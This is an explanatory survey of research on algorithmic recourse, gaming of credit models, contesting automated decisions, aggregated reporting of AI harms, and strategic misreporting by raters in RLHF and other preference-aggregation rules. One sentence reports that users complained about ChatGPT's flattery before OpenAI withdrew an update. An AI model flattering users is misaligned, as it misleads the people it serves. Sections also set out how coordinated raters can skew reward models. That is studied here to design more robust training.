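This guarantee covers κ only up to about 0.00000001 for the two loan datasets in the tests, but the values tried went as high as 15. Retraining often settled at values far above the guaranteed limit. On credit card records from Taiwan, it settled at every value tried, but on a partly artificial dataset it failed to settle at 5, 10 and 15. Adjusting the weights in small steps, instead of refitting the model each time, made steady progress on both.

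The paper presents causal recourse as a remedy for gaming, but its experiments compare a lender that allows for people's responses with one that ignores them, not causal recourse with ordinary recourse. The lender that allowed for responses made smaller errors, and its advantage grew as people responded more strongly. For the Taiwanese data, the researchers replaced actual defaults with probabilities from a model, and estimated the causal links by regression on an assumed graph. The result therefore shows that anticipating responses reduces errors if the lender's causal assumptions are right.

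### More mistakes even when people improve

If refused people make the easiest change that gets them approved, they end up only just at the approval threshold. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) show in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that this can make decisions less accurate, even if everyone who follows the advice really improves. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance. Ten of them would have repaid, so the lender makes 10 mistakes. If all 100 improve just enough to get approved, half will default, and the lender makes 50 mistakes. If they game the rule without becoming more likely to repay, 90 will default.

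Fokkema and colleagues proved that telling refused people how to get a different decision always raises the error rate of the best possible classifier, as long as somebody follows the advice. In an example with two overlapping groups, the rate rises from about 10% to 31% if people actually improve, and to 50% if they only game the classifier. Tests on real datasets mostly agreed. On census records, one kind of advice raised a standard statistical model's error from 21% to 30%, but cut another model's from 15% to 5%. The theorems don't cover classifiers that judge refused people badly, which may explain the exceptions. Nobody in these datasets had followed any advice, so the researchers used a separate model to generate the new outcomes.

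They conclude that recourse is not reliable enough for wide use. For people who really improve, this depends on counting every correct refusal as a success. If a lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, it breaks even on the 100 applicants who improve to a 50% chance of repaying, just as it did by refusing them. Fifty of them repay loans they would not otherwise have got, although the other 50 default. The case against advice that leads to gaming is much stronger, because the gains from 10 repaid loans don't cover the losses from 90 defaults.

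A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also raise its bar to cancel the effect. If people only game, the advice changes no decisions, as with the earlier bar of 650, but some applicants must game to get loans they would have got anyway. If people improve, the same applicants still get the loans, but some must become safer borrowers first, which reduces error.

### When places are limited

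Real improvement can also fail to change a decision because the number of loans is limited. Suppose the lender has money for only 400 loans, and 200 of the people it refused raise their scores to the old cutoff. Now 600 people meet that cutoff, so the lender has to raise it, even though it hasn't retrained its model.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) simulated this with income and credit data. When everyone was told to aim for the old cutoff, they put in effort, but few more of them were accepted than if they had done nothing. Higher targets worked better. One method got 10% of those originally refused accepted when they could make only small changes and 51% when they could make larger ones, but the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11 on the paper's scale. Giving everyone the same target also got about 51% accepted, with an effort of 0.61. With a fixed number of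 places, each person who got in this way displaced someone else.

An operator can limit wasted effort by advising only some people to try for a different decision, but it must then choose whom to advise. In one test, Jabbari's method gave advice to 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women. The advice raised men's acceptance rate by 23 percentage points and women's by 11, because the method's objective did not require equal treatment.

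Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, added people who fail to make the changes, delay reapplying or give up. Among those who carried out standard advice and reapplied, only about 40% were accepted. Setting a higher target could make the advice more reliable, but fewer people reached it. Guaranteeing the advice for five rounds instead of one made the changes harder still.

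### Limiting advice to causes

One response to these problems is to leave the decision rule unchanged and restrict the advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of an insurer whose model treats minivans as a sign of low risk because cautious drivers tend to choose them. The insurer can keep using minivans to predict risk but should not advise anyone to buy one.

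Fokkema and colleagues' theorem applies even when people really improve, so restricting advice to causes doesn't answer it. The advice also has to take people well past the acceptance threshold. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) therefore lets people choose the probability, γ, that following the advice leads to real success. Raising an applicant's chance of repaying from 10% to 95% leaves the lender with less risk than raising it to 50%, and approving that applicant is less likely to be a mistake than the earlier refusal was. If the model accepts people above a threshold *t*, their chance of acceptance is at least (γ − *t*)/(1 − *t*). With a γ of 0.95 and a *t* of 0.5, that is at least 90%.

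In the researchers' simulation of hiring programmers, ordinary and causal recourse recommended only cosmetic changes to GitHub profiles, and almost nobody became qualified. The improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or gain experience, which takes far more effort. An applicant who needs a job soon might reasonably prefer the cosmetic advice if the employer will honour it.

An operator needs at least a correct causal graph to give improvement-focused advice, and König and colleagues admit that these are rarely available. A lender that wrongly believed that cards cause repayment would recommend them and start the same cycle again. Miller and colleagues' theorem explains why collecting more of the usual records won't show whether that belief is correct. A lender could test it by giving different advice to randomly chosen refused applicants and seeing who later repays, but it would have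 to lend to enough of them.

None of this work on recourse included such an experiment or tracked real people who had acted on the advice. The evidence is proofs and simulations, some based on real records. These show how recourse can fail, but provide no field data on how often people game it or how often it fails those who follow the advice in good faith.

### People whom no change can help

Some refused people can do nothing to get a different decision. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 150 loan applicants and a model that uses only whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both answers can change from no to yes but never back. The most accurate model refuses only the 42 people for whom both answers are yes, so none of them can change the decision, though 15 would have repaid. A model that approved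 everyone would leave nobody in this position, but it would make 60 mistakes instead of 48.

An operator can look for people with no recourse before it uses a model. Kothari and colleagues' method lists every combination of features that a person could reach and checks whether the model would approve any of them. If the list is complete and the model would approve none, that person has no recourse. The method ignores whether a change is an improvement, so it would count someone as having recourse even if their only way to get approved was to open dummy cards. Advice limited to causes would give that person nothing useful. For a content filter, though, a decision that nobody can change may be desirable, because it stops people from evading the filter.

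People who can't get a different decision by changing something about themselves can still appeal by showing that the decision was wrong. To do that, they need to know the actual reasons for the model's decision, including those that good advice would leave out. König and colleagues imagine someone refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with a high risk of Covid. That person can't change where they come from, but learning that it counted against them gives them grounds to challenge the decision.

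## What complaints can show about a system, and how they are counted

A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts that the software never saw. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out when evidence like this should lead an operator to reverse a decision by its own standards. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying, given the features *X* in its file, is above a threshold τ. Further evidence *E* is "overruling" if

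P(repays | *X*) and P(repays | *X*, *E*) fall on opposite sides of τ.

A lender that requires a 50% chance of repayment would refuse an applicant it rates at 40%. A signed contract for a better job, missing from the applicant's file, might raise that estimate to 70%. The refusal would then be wrong, even though it was right based on the file alone.

Freiesleben and colleagues proved that an operator who knows the true probabilities makes, on average, no more wrong decisions with extra evidence than without it. For example, if a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 40% chance of repaying, it makes 40 mistakes, because 40 of them would have repaid. Suppose it then learns that 50 of them hold a job contract and have a 70% chance of repaying, while the other 50 have a 10% chance. If it approves only those with contracts, 15 of them default and it wrongly refuses 5 of the others, so its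 mistakes fall from 40 to 20.

For a simple count of mistakes, the result holds only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. It would approve 100 applicants who each have an 85% chance, and 15 would default. If new evidence splits them into 50 who are certain to repay and 50 with a 70% chance, the lender refuses the second group and makes 35 mistakes, because 35 of those applicants would have repaid. The lender is still better off, because an 80% threshold in effect treats a default as four times as costly as a lost customer.

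A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes the operator sees the extra evidence for everyone. In practice, applicants send in a new contract but don't report a lost job. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the two sides want the same thing, as when an honest student and a school both want the innocent cleared, and leave conflicts of interest for later work. The operator also rarely has a model that includes *E*, so the applicant has to argue that *E* matters, and the two sides negotiate.

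People can also show that the operator's data about them are wrong. A refused applicant needs to see the file and try the correct income figure in the model to find out whether an outdated one mattered. The researchers recommend allowing a limited number of such queries, although these would also help someone work out which figure to fake. Common explanation methods give much weaker grounds for a challenge, because at best they show that the model makes a mistake about somebody similar.

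### Comparing shares of reports with shares of applicants

An applicant who gets a refusal overturned still doesn't know whether it was an isolated mistake or part of a pattern. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to look for patterns as reports arrive. For each group *G*, defined by features such as age and sex, they compare the group's share of all reports, μ, with its share of everyone the system judges, μ⁰. An administrator can often get μ⁰ from application records without knowing who suffered harm.

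A group may file many reports because it suffers more harm, or because its members report more readily. To separate these explanations, the researchers define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that someone reports divided by the probability that someone suffers harm. If ρ*ᴳ* is the same ratio within the group, then

μ / μ⁰ = (ρ*ᴳ* / ρ) × (P(harm | *G*) / P(harm)).

The last fraction is the group's relative risk, its rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the average, and its share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, its relative risk is at least β/*b*. In the paper's example, *b* is 1.25 and β is 1.75, so the group's rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average.

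Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them from the group. The lender wrongly refuses 2,000 of the 10,000, and applicants file 1,000 reports, an average of 0.5 per wrong refusal. The group files 175 reports, which is 1.75 times the 100 expected from its size. If the group files at most 1.25 times the average, or 0.625 reports per wrong refusal, then the lender wrongly refused at least 280 of its members. That is 28% of the group, compared with 20% of all applicants.

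With different assumptions, the same comparison can give an absolute rate of harm. If unharmed members of a group report at the average rate for the whole population, and harmed members report at twice that rate, then in a group with 1.5 times its expected share of reports, half of the members must have been harmed. In both calculations, the assumptions about who reports must come from outside the reports.

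### A test that allows for repeated checking

An administrator who checks each group's share of reports after every new report will eventually see a run from one group by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which stay valid however often the administrator checks. One of these tests works like a series of bets that a group's true share of reports is more than β times its share of the population.

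The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. If the limit is 17.5%, each report from the group might multiply the stake by 1.41, and each report from anyone else by 0.91. These figures assume a fixed betting rate, but the real test adjusts its bets as it goes. If the group's true share is no higher than the limit, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100.

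An administrator who watches 29 groups and accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm would flag a group when its stake reached 29/0.1 = 290. The chance of ever wrongly flagging any of the 29 is then at most 10%. If some group's true share is above the limit, the test will eventually raise an alarm, but small differences and small groups take longer to detect. Both guarantees are about shares of reports, so whether a flagged group also suffers more harm depends on the assumption about *b*.

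### Trials on vaccine and mortgage records

The researchers first tried the method on real reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two American health agencies run. Patients can report side effects to VAERS, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some. The researchers asked how soon the test would have shown that young men faced a higher risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after Covid-19 vaccination.

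With a limit of twice the expected share, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports of myocarditis, on 23 March 2021. With a limit of three times, it flagged them after 80 reports, on 5 April. Other versions of the test needed between 34 and 111 reports. The test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, after 241 to 612 reports, partly because regulators did not authorise vaccines for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. Later studies confirmed the pattern, so the test might have found it sooner and with less data. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and they had to estimate each group's share of vaccinations from separate figures for age and sex.

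The researchers had no collection of reports about mortgages to test, so they simulated one from 2019 application records from three large American lenders. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and compared 115 groups defined by sex, race and age. They tried three assumptions about which refused applicants report. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

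| Who reports | Reports before first alarm (limit 1.2) | Flagged group's relative risk | Reports before first alarm (limit 1.8) | Flagged group's relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people in financial difficulty | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even when people with healthy finances were the least likely to report, the flagged groups still suffered much more harm than average. A quicker version of the test, whose guarantee holds only approximately, was less reliable. In one setting it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

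The simulation also shows that *b* is hard to choose. The highest report-to-incidence ratio in any group was 1.4 times the average when mostly healthy applicants reported, 2.3 times when everyone did, and 2.7 times when mostly struggling applicants did. The assumed maximum of 1.25 would therefore have been too low for at least one group in all three cases, even though nobody in the simulation invented a refusal.

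### How a campaign breaks the inference

Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, suffers no more harm than anyone else, and files 100 of 1,000 reports. If someone then files 150 false reports in its name, the group accounts for 250 of 1,150 reports, or 21.7%. That is above the limit of 17.5%, and if the share stays there, the test will eventually raise an alarm. An administrator who still assumes that *b* is 1.25 will conclude that the group suffers at least 1.7 times the average harm. In fact, the false reports have raised the group's report-to-incidence ratio to 2.17 times the average, while its rate of harm has stayed the same.

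A campaign can have this effect even if every report is true. Suppose the lender wrongly refused 200 members of the group, and 100 of them had already reported it. If a community organisation persuades the other 100 to report as well, the group's share of reports rises to 200 in 1,100, or 18.2%. It would still be false to conclude that the group suffers more harm than others.

False reports can also hide real harm. A group that files 200 of 1,000 reports is above the 17.5% limit, but 143 invented reports from people outside the group would bring its share below that limit. An operator that feared a discrimination case would have a motive to encourage such false reports.

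### Checks, limits and rewards

One defence is to check a random sample of reports. If the administrator checks 50 of the 250 reports filed in the group's name, about 30 will be false, which suggests that about 100 of the 250 are genuine. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is probably between 70 and 130. The group would need 191 to pass the limit, given 900 genuine reports from everyone else, so a sample of 50 is enough to expose the campaign.

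This works only if someone can find out whether a report is true. A lender's records may show that a person applied and how much they owed, but not whether they would have repaid. Checking also can't correct for the community organisation's campaign, because all of its reports are genuine. To correct for the campaign, the administrator would need to know how many harmed people in each group stay silent.

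An administrator can instead accept only one report from each verified applicant. This stops one person from filing 150 reports, but 150 applicants could still agree to file one each. The administrator can also assume a larger *b*. If *b* is 2.5, a group needs 3.5 times its expected share of reports before the administrator can conclude that it suffers 1.4 times the average harm. The 150 false reports would no longer trigger the alarm, but neither would reports from a group that suffered twice the average harm and reported at the usual rate. Higher limits also delay the alarm. In the mortgage simulation, raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.8 meant waiting for 11 to 26 times as many reports.

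Many harmed people never report, and rewards could encourage more of them to do so. In their paper on aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues suggest paying people whose reports turn out to reflect a real problem. Such payments wouldn't deter someone who hopes to gain from a false alarm, unless that person also stood to lose something by making a false report. Dai and colleagues began to study strategic reporting in a 2025 workshop paper, including how to reward useful reports and how to draw conclusions when the people who report are not a random sample. The paper offers a general model, simple examples and open questions, but an administrator can't yet use it to work out how large a reward should be or how many reports to check.

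### Who runs a reporting scheme

In aggregated individual reporting, people report specific experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate that system, and certain results lead to action. Programmes that pay people to find flaws usually fix them one at a time, while well-known databases of AI incidents collect news stories about many different systems. Neither normally reveals a pattern in how one system treats people. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public aggregated reporting scheme in mainstream use for AI.

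If the operator runs the reporting scheme, it can compare the reports with its own records and change the system immediately. It can also restrict what people may report, keep the findings to itself or ignore them. A hospital that buys an AI scribe can't rewrite the software, but it can tell doctors when not to rely on it and press the supplier for changes.

A government agency or charity is more independent, but it may know little beyond what the reports contain and has to rely on publicity, legal action or new rules. Charities and researchers also struggle to fund this work for long. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped delivery workers check their pay, no longer exists.

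Social media posts can work as informal reports of faults. In 2025, users complained about ChatGPT's flattery before OpenAI withdrew an update. But posts spread when they are funny or shocking, so a fault that affects few people or looks dull in a screenshot may go unnoticed.

### What three schemes achieved

VAERS has the clearest route from reports to action. The agencies that run it look for side effects that people report unusually often, investigate them and can warn the public. This has uncovered several side effects. With myocarditis, individual doctors noticed the problem first, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the risk fell mainly on younger men.

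Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had no such authority over YouTube. In 2020 and 2021 it used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to collect reports of videos people regretted watching. According to Dai and colleagues, the study found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people in non-English-speaking countries fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study led it to change its algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether the reports improved anything.

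FairFare is a tool that collects records of rideshare fares and pay instead of complaints. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) built it with a Colorado union of rideshare drivers who suspected that Uber was keeping too much of each fare. The researchers first proposed that passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that they could lose their Uber accounts if a passenger complained, so the researchers switched to a service that, with a driver's permission, retrieves fares and pay from the driver's Uber account.

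Forty-five drivers shared data on 76,625 rides. In a survey, drivers guessed that Uber kept 55% of fares on average, but their records showed 33%, so relying on their guesses would have overstated Uber's share by two-thirds. The records still supported part of the complaint, because 33% is more than the 21% drivers thought would be fair. Using account records makes it hard for drivers to invent a low payment, but those who volunteer may not be typical.

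In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring rideshare companies to show drivers and passengers how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received, but it sets no limit on the company's share. Two union organisers told the researchers that FairFare had helped them negotiate and had influenced the bill's wording. The researchers couldn't trace any specific wording to their data, and acknowledged that organisers who hoped to keep working with them might be reluctant to criticise the project.

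People can use even reliable records selectively. Organisers found extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept at least 80% of the fare, more useful than averages. When the averages didn't support their arguments, they looked for other data that matched what drivers had told them.

### A complaint database under strain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, passes people's complaints to financial companies, which must respond. Dai and colleagues criticise this system for concentrating on individual cases, and knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from analysing the complaints together. Their criticism may understate the system's influence. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* describes the CFPB's complaint database as an early warning system that prompts the regulator to investigate companies.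 The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaign group, says state attorneys general use it in the same way.

Complaints to the CFPB about credit reports, which lenders use to judge applicants, rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. The CFPB attributes the rise to several causes, including companies that charge people to improve their credit records, influencers who urge followers to complain, and AI tools that can act on a person's behalf. Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026), a law firm's account of the CFPB's plans, reports the CFPB's warning that the data no longer give a reliable picture of the market.

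The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, disputes this explanation. It sees the volume of complaints as evidence that serious problems with credit reports persist, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). The CFPB's own figures give this view some support. The three main credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. They also reported correcting and deleting more inaccurate records than in earlier years.

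These figures don't settle the dispute, because real errors and unfounded complaints may both have increased. AI tools make it easier to write complaints, whether valid or unfounded. In terms of Dai and colleagues' test, the total could have risen because the rate of harm rose or because each harm produced more reports, and the total alone doesn't show which. An independent check of a random sample would be much more informative, if the checkers could see the underlying credit records.

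The CFPB has instead made complaining harder. In February 2026 it began telling people not to complain about a credit report unless they had first disputed it with the credit bureau. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that people must also agree to legally doubtful statements, even if their complaint is about a mortgage or debt collection. Industry groups have asked for identity checks and limits on multiple complaints from the same internet address, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*.

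Identity checks could stop people from using software to invent complainants, but limits on complaints from a shared address could also block members of one household or people using a library computer. If these measures deter some groups more than others, each group's share of complaints will change even if its rate of harm stays the same. The regulator developed its latest reforms with Equifax, Experian, TransUnion and other companies, so businesses that people complain about are helping to decide how people can complain.

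## Theory of combining feedback from people who want different things

Someone with the right records can check a complaint that a lender has the wrong income on file, but nobody can check a complaint that a chatbot is too cautious, because no record shows how cautious a person really wants it to be. The next person may also want the opposite. An operator that asks more people therefore faces a voting problem, because it must turn conflicting wishes into one system and each person can exaggerate to pull that system their way.

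### Averages and medians

Suppose five people share one setting for how much detail a chatbot gives. Their ideal settings are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and the operator uses the average, which is 5. If the last person reports 29 instead of 9, the average becomes 9, which is what they want. If the operator uses the median (the middle value) instead, the same false report leaves the setting at 5.

Exaggerating doesn't help here because someone who wants more than the median can move it only by reporting a figure below it, which takes the setting further from their ideal. This holds only if the options lie along a single scale and each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal in either direction.

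Limiting the rating scale reduces the effect of exaggeration but doesn't remove it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with ratings from 0 to 10. Two people rate an answer 6, and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person rates it 0 instead, the average drops from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

Another common defence is to discard the most extreme figures and average the rest. In the five-person example, dropping the highest and lowest leaves an average of 4.67. The person who wants 9 can no longer raise it, but the person who wants 6 can raise it to 5.67 by reporting 9. *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) found in theory and in experiments that voters keep exaggerating unless the operator discards nearly all the figures.

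The median can still be gamed because it counts every account equally. Someone who wants 9 can make 9 the median by opening four extra accounts that all report 9.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the protection the median gives against dishonest voting on a single scale does not extend to voting in general. Suppose people may rank the options in any order, and a rule picks a winner from their rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, either one particular person always gets their favourite, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by ranking dishonestly. With only two options, a majority vote is safe, because voting for the one you like less can never help you.

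The theorem doesn't apply to the median because the median doesn't allow every ranking. For example, someone whose ideal setting is 3 can't prefer 9 to 5. Real preferences may not meet this condition, since a user might want a chatbot either to answer a medical question fully or to decline, and think a vague half-answer is worse than both.

The theorem doesn't show how often people can gain by lying or how hard it is to work out which lie would help them. People who don't know the rule, or what others want, may find this difficult, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* warns operators not to rely on that difficulty.

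### How chatbot training counts votes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, also combines votes. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The operator then trains a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

P(raters choose *y* over *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))).

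Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that is one point ahead should win 73% of the time, and one that is three points ahead 95%. Finally, the operator adjusts the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often without straying too far from how it behaved before.

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion. When raters want different things, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often voters prefer each one to the alternatives, on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted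 win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. Sixty prefer A to B and B to C, while forty prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Average win rate if everyone is honest | Average win rate if 21 of A's supporters rank C above B |
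|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 59.5% |
| C | 20% | 30.5% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that a narrower majority loves. But 21 of A's supporters can make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, even though none of them wants C.

Small technical choices can also change the winner. Some operators replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A would then beat B without anyone lying. Adding three reworded versions of B to the comparisons would also make A win, because B would split the votes evenly with each of them and its average would fall to 58%.

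Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more reassuring result about misreporting, but for a different kind of system. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a system that looks for the highest-scoring answer, whereas the one in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model chooses between two options at a time and in effect copies a randomly drawn rater. An A supporter who falsely claims to prefer C to B then only makes the system choose C over B more often. Ordinary training is strategyproof in this model if raters always pick the option they prefer and the system later faces the same mix of choices as they did. In practice, as Halpern and colleagues note, the final stage of training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the chatbot gives an answer. The more strongly an operator trains the system to maximise the score, the more the Borda result applies.

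### What one strategic rater can do

A single rater can do great damage when the training method tries to measure how much each person cares. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied methods that estimate how much weight each rater puts on features of an answer, such as accuracy or length. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, uses cautious estimates of the weights to maximise the raters' average benefit.

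Their proof uses a case like this. Nine raters care only about accuracy and a tenth cares only about brevity, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0.1 for brevity and 0.995 for its use of headings, which nobody cares about. With honest feedback, A is worth 8.91 in total and B 0.1, so the method picks A. If the tenth rater instead answers as though they cared only about headings, with a weight of 9, B appears to be worth 8.955, and the method picks it. The raters' total real benefit falls from 8.91 to 0.1, all of which goes to the rater who lied.

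The rater can appear to care intensely without stating a weight of 9, by choosing the same way every time. Under the formula above, someone with a mild preference chooses the answer they like better only somewhat more than half the time. The example also depends on the other nine being honest about how mild their preferences are. If each of them claimed a weight of 9 for accuracy, A would win easily, so people who don't exaggerate are at a disadvantage under this method.

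Raters can game MaxMin-RLHF, a method that aims to protect the worst-off rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a rater can get their favourite answer by pretending that the alternative would leave them with nothing.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that in the worst case, any strategyproof method gives *k* raters at most 1/*k* of the benefit they could have had. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies a version of the impossibility theorem that allows for chance.

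To see where the loss comes from, suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. Choosing the compromise gives a total value of 9.9, while always following one rater, or following one drawn at random, gives about 1. Any method that could reliably find the compromise would sometimes reward a rater for hiding how much they like the compromise.

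This is a worst case, and the researchers avoid it by assuming that the system can raise or lower each feature of its answers independently. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in four steps:

1. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. It works out a range of weights that those comparisons leave plausible.
3. It takes the median across raters for each feature separately, for every plausible combination of weights.
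4. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

If the estimates are precise, only the direction of each median matters. The system pushes a feature as high as it can if most raters want more of it, and as low as it can if most want less. This amounts to a separate two-way vote on each feature, and raters can't gain by misreporting what they want in a two-way vote. But features of real answers often conflict. For example, a chatbot can't keep adding detail while keeping its answers short.

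The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate weights from a limited number of comparisons. With *n* comparisons per rater and *d* features, the most anyone can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. They must also cover the full range of behaviour that a false report could produce. The loss compared with the best possible system is at most roughly

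√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

leaving out constants and smaller factors. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second. To keep the second term steady with ten times as many raters, each of them would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons. The bound may be too cautious, but it suits a small panel of paid raters better than thousands of affected people who each rate a few answers.

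The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the average as more raters join. That happens if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if a few people care far more than the rest. The work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with a real chatbot or real raters.

### Paying for honest answers

Another approach keeps a rule that rewards lying but uses money to cancel the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several such schemes. VCG payments, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charge people for the loss their report causes others. Suppose everyone else would gain 30 in total from answer A over answer B. A rater whose report tips the result to B must pay 30. If B is worth only 20 more than A to that rater, tipping the result by claiming 40 would mean paying 30 for a gain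 of 20, which leaves them 10 worse off.

Other schemes pay raters by comparing their answers. Output agreement pays two raters when their answers match. Bayesian truth serum also asks people to predict what others will answer, and pays more for answers that are more common than predicted. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a platform gives workers more influence or pay over time if their feedback is truthful.

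These schemes fit paid raters, who usually have little at stake and want to be hired again. A refused borrower may apply only once, so future influence means little to them, and a bonus of a few dollars won't outweigh a loan. VCG would charge affected people for changing a decision, which would be hardest for the poorest to afford. Paying raters to match each other can also push minorities to hide their views. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, a member of the other 20% would match a randomly chosen rater about one time in five by answering honestly and four times in five by lying. Payments are more promising when people report facts that someone can later check, as in a field experiment in India.

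*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that operators can't feasibly check anonymous users with contracts, performance tests or questions with known answers. It proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and trusting users who prefer the stronger model's answers. This could filter out careless clicking, but someone running a campaign to skew feedback on one topic could pass by answering honestly on all the others.

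### Rare lies and intense minorities

An operator could reasonably doubt that it needs this protection. One rating among thousands rarely changes a chatbot, so most people have little reason to work out a clever lie. None of the theoretical papers on chatbot training measured how often raters misreport. Experiments by Louis and colleagues show that people exaggerate when they can see how it would help, but voters in an experiment know the rule and their own influence better than most chatbot users do.

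The doubt is weaker where a group can coordinate, as A's 21 supporters did, or where few people give feedback. Even then, changing the voting rule may not be the best defence. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists incentives and the choice of whom to sample. For example, an operator can make it harder for a campaign to supply most of the raters by inviting a random selection of verified customers.

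The more serious objection is that robust rules can leave people who care a great deal with no influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information makes each of 80 richer students worse off by 1 unit and each of 20 poorer students better off by 50. Including it would benefit students by 9.2 units on average, but the median student would lose 1. A median rule would therefore leave the information out, however many students voted in those proportions.

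Ordinary training would leave it out too, because a comparison between two answers shows which one a student prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit. Asking students how strongly they feel would show this if they were honest, but richer students could falsely claim that reading about grants harms them by 50. The researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

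Averages can protect a minority even when everyone exaggerates. Suppose 60 people want a setting of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 40 want 8. If the operator uses the median, the setting will be 2. If the operator uses the average, the first group will report 0 and the second 10, which gives 4. If only 10 of the 100 people wanted 8, the other 90 could keep the setting at 2. Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, found that averaging protects a minority if the minority is large enough, or if the majority's choice is bad enough for the minority. But once everyone exaggerates, the result depends on the size of each group, not on how much its members care.

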